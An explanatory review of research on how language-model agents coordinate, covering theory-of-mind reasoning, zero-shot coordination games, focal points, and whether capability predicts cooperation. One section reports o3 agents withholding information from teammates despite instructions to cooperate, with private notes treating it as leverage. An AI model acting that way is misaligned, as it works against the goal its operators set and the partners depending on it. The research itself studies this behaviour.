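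Deeper reasoning about others also helps agents in negotiation, which is a mixed-motive game. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014) report in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* that first-order theory of mind helped agents offer better trades. Second-order agents did better still because they took account of the competing offers that others might make. Reasoning beyond the second order brought diminishing returns.

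The results are more complicated when the agents share a goal. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated pairs of agents that have to invent a code. Each agent has a token on a three-by-three board. One agent, the Sender, sees the target squares for both tokens, while the other, the Receiver, sees neither. The Sender moves first and can communicate only through the path its token takes to its target. The Receiver then moves its token to the square it thinks the Sender meant. Both learn whether they succeeded, but after a failure the Receiver doesn't learn which square was right. Each pair played until it had succeeded with all 56 goals.

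Two order-0 agents are very bad at this game because they learn opposite lessons from a failure. Suppose the Sender traces a path to indicate the top right square, and the Receiver goes to the square below it. The Sender concludes that this path makes the Receiver go to the lower square, and will use it for that purpose. The Receiver concludes that the path can't mean the lower square, and will go somewhere else next time. An order-1 Receiver does better because it considers what the Sender has just learned. It realises that the Sender will now use the path to mean the lower square, so both agents come to use it that way.

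The table shows the average number of failures before a pair had a working code. In the first version, Senders preferred the shortest path. In the second, they preferred short paths that crossed the Receiver's target, as people tend to do.

| Sender's order | Receiver's order | Failures, shortest paths | Failures, paths through the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 771 | 776 |
| 0 | 1 | 49 | 7 |
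| 0 | 2 | 290 | 109 |
| 1 | 0 | 221 | 225 |
| 1 | 1 | 139 | 85 |
| 1 | 2 | 108 | 13 |
| 2 | 0 | 258 | 249 |
| 2 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 144 | 0 |

With the shortest paths, the best pair was an order-0 Sender with an order-1 Receiver, and failures increased when either agent reasoned more deeply. Two order-1 agents failed almost three times as often as the best pair. A Sender that can reason about its partner is therefore better off not doing so if the Receiver already does.

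When the Sender used paths through the Receiver's target, order-2 reasoning became useful to the Sender, and pairs of an order-2 agent with an order-1 or order-2 agent never failed. Suppose both tokens start in the centre, the Sender's own target is the top left square, and the Receiver's is the top right. The Sender could go right, up, left and left, but that path crosses the middle right and top right squares, and an order-1 Receiver would have to guess between them. An order-2 Sender anticipates the ambiguity and goes up, right, left and left instead, which avoids the middle right square. This path also crosses the top middle square, but the Sender could have taken a shorter route if it had meant that one. The Receiver can therefore identify its target the first time it sees the path.

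The deeper reasoning worked because both agents already assumed that a Sender's path would cross the Receiver's target. Without that shared assumption, reasoning at order 2 gave no further benefit. Equal depth did no harm in the successful pairs because a Sender and a Receiver have different roles and act one after the other, so they avoid the symmetry that can leave two agents stuck when they choose at the same moment.

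### Giving language models help with modelling partners

Researchers have tried to improve language-model agents by adding explicit steps for reasoning about others. Mu and colleagues describe such designs as clearly effective and cite two influential examples: *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (2023), by Li, Chong and colleagues, and *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), by Cross, Xiang and colleagues. Mu and colleagues list the second among work that uses theory of mind to cope when an agent sees only part of what is going on.

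Mu and colleagues report that Li and colleagues, as well as Shao and colleagues (2024), found that higher-order reasoning did not necessarily improve performance. Earlier work had suggested that language models are poor at such reasoning or that it leads them to overthink. Mu and colleagues think that a mismatch between the agents' orders is the deeper cause. Results from their two-option matrix game partly support this. The same order-2 agent scored 75 with a partner of order 1 and 0 with partners of order 0 and 2, so inability cannot explain the zeros. But their software led the model through the reasoning in stages, so a model left to reason on its own might still fail for lack of ability. Shao and colleagues tried a different remedy for mismatch, matching agents with suitable partners according to their orders.

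The newest of these methods, ToM2Vec, trains the model instead of prompting it. Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that when an agent describes its partner's thinking in words, it tends to commit to one guess even if several are plausible. Their method has the agent represent its partner's thinking as 10 lists of numbers inside the model, which could capture several possibilities at once. During training, two copies of Qwen3-8B play together. One copy writes out its reasoning, software condenses that reasoning into 10 lists, and the other copy learns to predict them from what it can see of the game. The training rewards only accurate prediction, not success in the game. When the trained agent plays, it first produces its 10 lists, then uses them as input when it reasons and acts.

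In the three standard Overcooked kitchens, ToM2Vec raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7. Methods that worked through text gained much less:

- Prompting the agent to think about its partner's observations, goals and next actions brought the average to 96.4.
- Training the agent to write a summary of its partner's reasoning brought it to 97.6.
- Having the agent reason three times and take the majority choice, without being told to think about its partner at all, brought it to 98.7.

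The last result suggests that some of the apparent benefit of theory-of-mind prompting comes simply from more thinking. ToM2Vec's larger gain is harder to explain that way. In 98.6% of cases, the 10 lists derived from the partner's true situation matched what the partner had been thinking better than lists derived from false versions of it, such as a different kitchen.

To measure how much better partner modelling could help, Sivakumaran and colleagues gave the agent its partner's real next action and intention. The average score rose by 23 points to 117.7, and ToM2Vec achieved about half that gain. Partner modelling was still not the main limit on these pairs' scores. When the researchers replaced one of two untrained Qwen3-8B agents with GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, the average score rose from about 96 to 167. Training the remaining Qwen3-8B agent with ToM2Vec added another 17 points,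 even though it had not trained with GPT-5.4.

The method also helped in two other cooperative tasks, although the samples were tiny. Pairs caught a fleeing opponent in all 6 trials, up from 4, and escaped from a pursuer in 11 of 12 trials, up from 9. It helped less in the card game Hanabi. The same training made agents better at working out an opposing team's secret code, so it can help in competition too.

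### Do theory-of-mind tests predict coordination?

Psychologists often test theory of mind with questions. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, Anne moves it, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Someone who understands that Sally now has a false belief will answer that she will look where she left it. Researchers ask language models similar questions, but high scores may not mean that a model will coordinate well.

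In a small comparison, Sivakumaran and colleagues stopped Overcooked games at various points and asked the agent three multiple-choice questions, each with six possible answers. They asked what the partner believed the agent was trying to do, which job the partner was pursuing, and what the partner would do next. Each percentage in the table comes from 300 questions, and random guessing would score 16.7%.

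| Version of Qwen3-8B | Partner's belief | Partner's job | Partner's next move | Average game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 41.7% | 53.0% | 55.3% | 94.7 |
| Prompt to think about the partner | 40.0% | 55.0% | 56.3% | 96.4 |
| SimToM, a prompt to take the partner's view first | 43.7% | 54.7% | 58.0% | 96.7 |
| Training to summarise the partner's reasoning | 46.7% | 59.3% | 61.3% | 97.6 |
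| Majority of three attempts | 44.0% | 54.7% | 57.7% | 98.7 |
| Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent | 45.7% | 60.3% | 60.0% | 98.9 |
| ToM2Vec | 52.3% | 62.3% | 64.0% | 106.7 |

Versions that answered more questions correctly generally scored higher in the game. The linear correlation between a version's average accuracy on the three questions and its game score is about 0.9, but much of this is due to ToM2Vec, which did best on both measures. Without it, the correlation is about 0.7 across only six versions, and some of the differences between those versions are no larger than chance would produce. Agents that had learned to summarise their partner's reasoning beat the majority-of-three agents on all three questions but scored slightly lower in the game.

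The comparison also favours the tests, because all seven versions run on one small model and every question is about the agent's own game. A general test of stories about other people's beliefs is much less closely related to coordination. Sivakumaran and colleagues report that ToM2Vec also improved performance on questions like the Sally-Anne test, but that doesn't show whether a model that answers such questions well will be a good partner.

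An agent that does well on theory-of-mind tests may still coordinate poorly. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally looks in the same place whether or not anyone predicts it, so the question has one right answer. In a game, the partner may be adjusting to the agent's choice while the agent is adjusting to the partner's. In the two-option matrix game, Mu and colleagues' order-2 agent represented what its partner expected of it, as a harder theory-of-mind test requires, and it scored 0 with a copy of itself. An order-0 agent, which represented nothing about its partner's mind, scored 75 with an order-1 partner.

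How well an agent coordinates also depends on its partner, so testing an agent alone can't show how well it will coordinate. In de Weerd and colleagues' second version of the code game, an order-1 Receiver failed an average of 7 times with an order-0 Sender, 85 times with an order-1 Sender, and never with an order-2 Sender.

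## Can agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners when they cannot talk?

Some agents will meet partners from other developers that they know nothing about, and may have to act before either can send a message. Researchers call coordinating with such a partner, without prior communication or joint training, zero-shot coordination.

High training scores can hide an agent's inability to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. Developers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. The two copies can score well with any code that works between them, even an arbitrary one. Cross-play pairs an agent with an independently produced partner to test whether the agent's habits work with others.

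### A signal with no agreed meaning

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with nine small games, of which Cat and Dog is the simplest. A wall separates two players, Alice and Bob, who share one reward. Alice sees an animal on her side, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to name it. Alice can switch on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, without penalty. She can also remove the wall, for a penalty of 5, or end the game.

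| What Alice does | What Bob does | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the wall | Sees the animal and names it | 5 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Guesses, reading the light as Alice meant it | 10 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Guesses, reading the light the opposite way | −10 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Ends the game | Nothing | 1 |

Turning the light on can mean cat or dog, and either code earns 10 if both players use it. Agents that trained together share a code and score 10 every time. Agents that trained separately are as likely to have opposite codes as the same one, so they average 0. Removing the wall earns a sure 5 and requires no code. Alice should use the light only if she is more than 75% sure that Bob reads it as she does, and Bob should guess only if he is more than 52.5% sure of his answer.

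Many real situations have no equivalent of removing the wall. In Hammond and colleagues' driving experiment, the models trained on American and Indian rules each followed the correct rule for its own country, and neither could tell that the other had learned a different one. Hammond and colleagues caution that the experiment is simple and may not reflect how cars with complex sensors and continuous steering behave.

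### Remedies from reinforcement learning

Researchers first studied zero-shot coordination in reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Developers could agree in advance on a general training method, but not on how to play any particular game. Researchers asked which method would lead separately trained agents to behave compatibly.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a training method called other-play in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of swapping its labels that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In Cat and Dog, swapping "on" and "off" is a symmetry. During training, the agent plays with a copy of itself whose labels are swapped at random. A code for the light then works half the time and earns 0 on average, so the agent learns to remove the wall.

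Hu and colleagues found that agents trained this way could play the cooperative card game Hanabi with other AI agents and with people. One limitation is that someone has to specify the symmetries for the training program, which is easy for a card game but harder for driving.

In off-belief learning (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), an agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random. Bob would learn nothing about the animal from a light set at random, so he declines to guess. Alice expects this, and compares 0.5 for using the light with 1 for ending the game and 5 for removing the wall. She removes the wall, and Bob can see the animal for himself whatever her reasons were.

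These methods still assume that developers all use the same method. Researchers often test them by pairing agents from separate runs of one training program, which differ only in their random starting points. Agents from different companies would differ much more. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) evaluates how robust the methods are to implementation details.

### How language models play Cat and Dog

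Language models could have an advantage here, because they can reason about an unfamiliar game from a written description. Hayler and colleagues tested them in two forms. A text agent reads the description and chooses one player's actions as the game goes on. A code agent writes a program in advance for both players, Alice and Bob, and the researchers can then pair Alice from one program with Bob from another. The researchers told the models that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim to coordinate with them.

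Each of five models wrote six programs to play Cat and Dog. The table shows the average reward when a program was paired with itself, with another program by the same model, and with a program by a different model.

| Model | One program | Two programs, same model | Two programs, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
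| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| Average | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

Almost every program contained a code that worked with itself. Across models, the programs did about as badly as if they had chosen their codes by coin toss, far below the 75% agreement that would justify using the light. Some programs paired cat with "on" because each came first in its list. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs cat with "off". An alphabetical rule would not work between languages either, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

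Text agents also did much worse than the safe 5 when they played with other models. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro was Alice and GPT-5.2 was Bob. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then decided that light on usually goes with the first option, cat. GPT-5.2 treated the light as an active warning and called "on" for dog the natural convention. It didn't consider declining to guess, and the pair lost 10. Gemini had identified the problem but used the light anyway because removing the wall would have lowered the score by 5.

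Hayler and colleagues then put each model in the same position 100 times to see how consistently it acted. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned the light on as Alice, whether they saw a cat or a dog. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so he guesses right half the time. This probably happens because a text agent sees one animal at a time and can find a reason to turn on the light for either, whereas a program has to specify what Alice will do in both cases.

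Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe policy, which was to remove the wall as Alice and to decline to guess as Bob when they saw only the light. But their success depended on the wording. Both models removed the wall less often when the light was described as red or blue instead of "on" or "off", while GPT models removed it more often. The rewards were the same, so a model reasoning only about the game would have acted as before. Qwen3-14B and OLMo also played much worse when they had to choose without reasoning first.

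Cat and Dog does not show whether models fail because they do not notice that no convention exists, or because they notice but misjudge how their partner will read the light. Hayler and colleagues think both contribute.

Similar failures occurred in most of the other games. Hayler and colleagues found that two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, and two of GPT-5.2, failed often in seven of the nine. They also tested a small version of Hanabi, in which players can see their partner's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints. Failures there mostly came from conventions that only one player was following. For example, a player might take a hint to mean that every hinted card should be played, when their partner had not intended that. They report that the strongest language-model agents in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) averaged around 15 points out of 25 in full-size Hanabi. Experienced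 people score more than 20, and the best reinforcement-learning methods for zero-shot coordination score more than 24.

### Do copies of one model coordinate?

The programs give mixed support to Hammond and colleagues' suggestion that agents built on the same model may find each other easier to predict. Two programs written by the same model nearly always used the same code if the model was Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2, while two written by Claude Opus 4.5 usually used opposite codes. There were only three pairs of programs per model, but they show that programs written by the same model do not always make the same choice.

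Hayler and colleagues also told text agents that they were playing with an identical copy of themselves. If a model always finds the same code natural, this information should let it use the light safely and earn 10. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in only about 5% of games, down from about 75%. As Alice, it almost always turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal was useless even to a copy. Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed the wall about half the time when they saw a dog, down from more than 95%, and guessed more often as Bob. The models acted as though a copy would understand their signals, but they had no consistent code.

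Copies can also get stuck when each yields to the other. Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Such caution works well with human drivers, who tend to go first, but two cautious cars can wait indefinitely. One of the nine games reproduces this situation with a tunnel that is too narrow for two players at one point. But two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast never failed in 50 games, and two copies of GPT-5.2 failed in 2%.

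Repeated play gives copies of a model another way to coordinate. In one game, two players chose among five identical levers for ten rounds and earned a point each time they matched. The researchers shuffled the numbering separately for each player, so "always choose lever 1" would not work. Players who choose at random until they match, then keep that lever, would average about 6.4 points. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.1, and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 7.2.

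### Does more reasoning help?

A model that recognised the problem but still used the light might do better if it thought for longer. Hayler and colleagues tested this using settings that control how much a model reasons before answering. The table shows how often three 2026 models, playing as Alice, removed the wall. In the remaining games, they used the light.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
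|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning made a very large difference to Claude Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol still used the light 89% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. A newer model can be worse at this game than its predecessor, although one game is little evidence of a wider trend.

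More reasoning sometimes hurt smaller models' performance. GPT-5 mini's average reward when paired with a copy of itself fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that with more reasoning, these models were more likely to invent a shared convention and assume their partner would follow it. They report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.4 at low, medium and high effort are too close to show a trend, given the random variation.

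### Shared written principles

Since the models often knew that their codes were arbitrary, Hayler and colleagues tried telling them not to rely on such codes. They call this kind of instruction a coordination-friendly definition, a short set of general principles that independent developers could agree to give their agents, much as they might agree on a training method. The first version told agents to reject any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. To check an action, an agent should ask whether a different, equivalent signal would work as well and whether the two players' roles could be reversed.

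With this instruction, text agents always removed the wall in Cat and Dog, including when they played with other models. The average score for programs by different models rose from −0.5 to 4.5. In a later test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, every pairing scored 5 in every game. The same pairings averaged about 3.3 without help, and about 4.3 when the prompt included examples of good coordination from other games. These averages come from only five games per pairing, so the benefit of the examples is uncertain.

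In all these tests, both players had the same principles, but the rewards suggest that caution from just one player would help. If only Alice has the principles, she removes the wall and any competent Bob can name the animal. If only Bob has them, he declines to guess when he sees the light, and the pair gets 0.5 without risking −10. Developers could therefore benefit from adopting such principles before everyone else agrees to them, at least in games like this one.

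But the instruction also makes agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, with levers in place of animals, players earn 50 if they reveal the answer every time. They can do much better by using a signal in the first round and letting Bob guess. Both players learn from the reward whether he read the signal correctly, so they have a code for the other nine rounds. They end with 100 if the first guess was right and 80 if it was wrong, an average of 90. Without the instruction, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both averaged exactly 50.

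Hayler and colleagues' failure rates do not reflect this loss. They counted a ten-round game as a failure if the score was 49.5 or less, so a pair that never tried to build a code always counted as a success. The instruction reduced failures from 4% to zero for Grok and from 16% to zero for GPT-5.2, even though Grok's average score nearly halved.

In another game, two players had to cross a bridge that would collapse if both stayed on it for too long. The instruction stopped the collapses that Grok 4.1 Fast had caused, which improved its average score from about −150 to −16. But the failure rate, which also counted very slow crossings, rose from 14% to 30% because each player often waited for the other to go first.

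The researchers also had GPT-5.4 propose and revise definitions automatically, keeping those that helped independently written programs work together. The resulting definition was about a third as long as the original and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent. It begins, "Prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". Gains for other models were modest, and neither definition improved play in the small version of Hanabi.

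Hayler and colleagues consider too much caution preferable to failures caused by arbitrary conventions. That is reasonable when a mismatch means a crash and the safe option is nearly as good. Off-belief learning can also make agents too cautious, since an agent that interprets its partner's actions as random will ignore a code the two have just established. No method yet reliably avoids both excessive caution and failures caused by arbitrary conventions.

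### When the setting supplies a convention

Partners can also coordinate without talking by choosing an option that stands out instead of a safe one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often do this because they expect others to notice the same option, which is called a focal point. If two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match, choosing at random succeeds 1% of the time. People often do better by choosing 1, 50 or 100.

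*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) relates focal points to symmetry. Players can sort the options into groups of equivalent options. If just one option is in a group of its own, both players can settle on it. For example, 50 is the only number from 1 to 99 without a mirror image on the other side. In Cat and Dog, the two codes are mirror images of each other, so neither stands out.

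Language models can use clues in the wording of a game that earlier reinforcement-learning methods ignored. Hayler and colleagues adapted a card game in which the first player can play A or C to signal whether a card is a 1 or a 2, or play B for a safe 8 points. Either pairing of letters with numbers earns 10 if both players use it. Programs written by different models averaged 9.5 because nearly all paired A with 1 and C with 2. Methods that ignore the meaning of labels would choose the safe 8.

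The same habit lowered scores in the original version of this game, where only the reverse pairing, A with 2 and C with 1, always earns 10. Agents can work out this pairing from the rewards alone, but some programs still followed the usual order, and programs by different models averaged 6.5. In another test, agents could match by choosing a lever with a slightly higher reward than the others or one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-reward lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Both were sensible focal points, but partners needed to choose the same one.

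Text agents did well in a game where a partner can work out what a hint means. One player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a hint. Suppose the partner holds a red 1 and a blue 2, the target, while the hinter holds a red 1 and a green 3. Showing the red 1 would point to the wrong card, so the hinter shows the green 3, and the partner can infer that the hinter did not mean the red 1. In situations like this, four recent models, paired with one another, always gave the hint a person would choose, and their partners always found the target. In the hardest situations, which also required the partner to notice a partial resemblance between cards, they succeeded 92% of the time. Programs written in advance did much worse at this game. The models can therefore reason about a partner's reasoning when the clues have a logical meaning.

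### Focal points for people and models

Aharon and colleagues compared language models with people on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, each with around 50 participants. Some people picked the option they liked, some guessed what another person had picked, and some tried to choose the same option as a partner. The models answered the same questions. For the guessing and matching tasks, they were told that their partner was another language model. Each question was asked 90 times in three different orders.

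Their measure starts with the probability that two players drawn at random gave the same answer. If m_j of n players choose option j, this probability is the sum of m_j(m_j − 1) over all options, divided by n(n − 1). Multiplying it by the number of options gives a score of about 1 when players choose at random. With five options, the score is 5 if everyone agrees, and about 3.4 if 40 of 50 players choose one option and 10 choose another.

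| Task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When the models had to match each other's answers, they agreed about as well as people did, or better. But they agreed nearly as well when they were picking answers without needing to match. People have different tastes, so their answers varied until they had a reason to converge, and their scores then rose by 0.7 in Amsterdam and 1.0 in Nottingham. The models' scores rose by 0.3 at most. Much of the models' success seems to come from having similar preferences, with little added by trying to find an answer that a partner would choose.

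Similar preferences help less when the partners come from different model families. The table compares only closely related models from one family. When Aharon and colleagues combined answers from Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the result was competitive with people in Amsterdam but clearly behind people in Nottingham. Most of these models are older than the ones Hayler and colleagues tested, so newer models might do better.

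In one of the Nottingham questions, people trying to match each other overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from five times of the week, while the models split between two answers. When the prompt told the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham and should choose accordingly, they chose Saturday night nearly every time. This prompt raised scores on most questions and brought mixed groups of models to or above the human level. But it also gave the models information about their partner that an agent meeting a stranger may not have.

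The other question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, which is useless to players who see the list in different orders. When advised to choose the option most unlike the others, the models chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their score for matching a partner was then 2.86, almost equal to the human score of 2.88. But a high score within each group does not show that people and models could coordinate with each other, since a person choosing Florida would not match a model choosing Ontario.

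More reasoning didn't reliably help here either. At higher reasoning settings, gpt-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option in the list. Aharon and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for the most distinctive option and prompts that explained four ways an option can stand out, but neither had much effect across the Nottingham questions.

They then tested whether attention to focal points would help a model find a missing hiker. The model was given a map of the area around the point where a search had begun and had to predict where the searchers found the hiker. Across 65 real cases, the best prompt about likely human behaviour reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases that GPT-5.5 had classified as focal, because the hiker was near something prominent such as a road or trail junction, the same prompt reduced the error from 2,580 to 2,410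 metres. GPT-5.5 was given the hiker's true location to classify the cases, so a real search team could not have known in advance which ones would benefit.

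## Do more capable models coordinate better?

The forecast that miscoordination will fade depends on general progress making models better partners, even if nobody trains them for it. This is a stronger claim than that teams of better models get more done, since a team can improve just because its members make fewer individual mistakes. Suppose one model solves 48% of tasks alone and 30% in pairs, and its successor solves 80% alone and 50% in pairs. The successor's pairs succeed far more often, but for both models, working in pairs lowers the success rate by three-eighths.

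### When helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, placed ten copies of one model in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. They divided 100 pieces of information among the agents, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four specific pieces, and a public directory listed who held what. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it liked, for free. Agents kept a copy of any piece they sent. The instructions told every agent to maximise the company's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others to do so.

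The best policy is easy to find. An agent should ask for every piece it lacks, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it can. It can request pieces in one round and submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or about 200 in all. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204, because the agents accumulated pieces over time. The task has few of the usual obstacles to coordination, since messages always arrive, agents don't have to guess a convention, and nobody gains by lying.

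Yadav and colleagues also ran versions in which software took over one side of the exchange. When software answered every request truthfully, the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a poor result suggests they were unable to do the job. When software made all the requests, the agents had to decide whether to send what others needed, so a poor result suggests they were unwilling to help. Two other versions tested remedies, one by spelling out the best policy in the instructions and the other by paying agents a $1,000 bonus for each piece they sent, compared with $10,000 for a finished task.

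The table shows how many tasks each team completed, as a percentage of 204.

| Model | No help | Automatic sharing | Automatic requests | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 75% | 70% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 95% | 19% | 77% | 67% |
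| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 26% | 86% | 37% | 33% |
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 14% | 30% | 10% | 7% |

OpenAI's o3 completed about a third as many tasks as o3-mini, its smaller and weaker relative. Yadav and colleagues compared each model's unaided results to its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The correlation was 0.16 (p = 0.71), and they conclude that capability does not predict cooperation.

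Eight models are too few to establish that. In a sample this small, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data don't rule out a strong link in either direction. The contrast between o3 and o3-mini is large and held up over five runs of each, but it is only one pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, as did GPT-5 mini compared with the older GPT-4.1 mini. The rating is also a rough proxy of capability, since people who vote on chat answers aren't judging whether a model can carry out a long task. All eight models date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced most of them.

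### Unwilling or unable?

When software answered every request for information, o3's score rose from 17% to 95%, so its agents knew how to ask for information and use it. When software made every request instead, o3 scored only 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 could do the task but withheld information from its partners. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking for it, scoring 86% when software made the requests but only 26% when software answered them.

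The private notes that agents wrote before acting support this reading of o3. The researchers searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5 mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called some information "a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the task rewarded bargaining. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may be rationalisations rather than the real reasons for a choice.

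They also describe o3-mini as unwilling, but the evidence for that is weaker. Without help, its agents answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes contained phrases about withholding. But its output fell by two-thirds when software made the requests. Unwillingness alone can't explain that, because agents that share when a partner asks should also share when software asks for the partner. Part of the drop came from agents submitting only 61% of the tasks for which they had every piece, down from 95% without help. The software sent requests to every listed holder in every round, and the agents may have lost track of their own work in the extra messages.

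The remedies don't divide the models neatly either. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as expected if its agents saw no reason to share. But GPT-5 mini, which also looked unwilling in the automated tests, gained more from the spelled-out policy than from the bonus. Its agents may not have understood that cooperating meant sending information to anyone who asked. If so, three lines of instruction fixed much of the problem. With the same instructions, o3 still reached only 31%.

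Yadav and colleagues also hid some information from the agents, including a board that showed how much each agent had earned. GPT-4.1 mini then completed 25 tasks instead of 12, and GPT-5 mini's output rose 49%. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell 15%, though its results varied so much between runs that this may be chance. The researchers suggest that seeing other agents' earnings encouraged competition, but the same change also removed public notices and the agents' own earlier notes, so they can't tell which of the three caused the effect.

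The differences between models mostly persisted in longer runs and larger teams. With 30 rounds, o3 reached about 25% of the maximum. With 20 agents instead of ten, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% to 73% of the maximum, but DeepSeek-R1 completed about as many tasks as before even though the maximum had doubled.

Whether these failures count as miscoordination depends on what the agents were trying to achieve. The instructions gave them a common goal, but the software credited each task to the agent that submitted it. An agent that cared only about its own earnings had no reason either to help or to refuse. Its refusal would then fit the definition of conflict, because a partner could have gained at no loss to the agent. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether agents with the same instructions pursue the same goal, which the optimistic argument assumes. It provides less evidence on whether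 better communicators coordinate better once they share a goal. Still, companies may well give their agents a shared goal but record each agent's performance separately.

### Stronger teams and stronger solo agents

A larger comparison found that stronger models did better in teams, but also did better alone. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a solo agent with four kinds of team:

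- members that worked separately, after which software put their answers together
- a leader that assigned work to the others and combined their results
- equals that discussed the task over several rounds
- a leader whose team members could also talk to each other

The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team design, using the same instructions and tools throughout and giving each team the same total number of steps as the solo agent. Success rose steadily with a model's score on a general intelligence index under every design. But teams performed 0.3% worse than the solo agent on average, with individual results ranging from 80.8% better to 70% worse.

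| Tasks | Solo agent | Team with a leader | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |

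Whether the work could be divided mattered most. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the leader then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object in three steps. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the materials, although neither job needed a separate agent. Because the number of steps was fixed, sending messages left fewer steps for the task.

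Kim and colleagues report that teams tend to stop helping once a solo agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If so, teams would become less useful as individual agents improve, and a leader's skill at coordinating would matter less than how much room for improvement the solo agent leaves. The financial tasks fit this pattern. Google's and Anthropic's models each succeeded 28% of the time alone, and adding a leader raised their success rates to 74% and 64%, respectively. OpenAI's models rose from 46.5% to 79%, a smaller relative gain.

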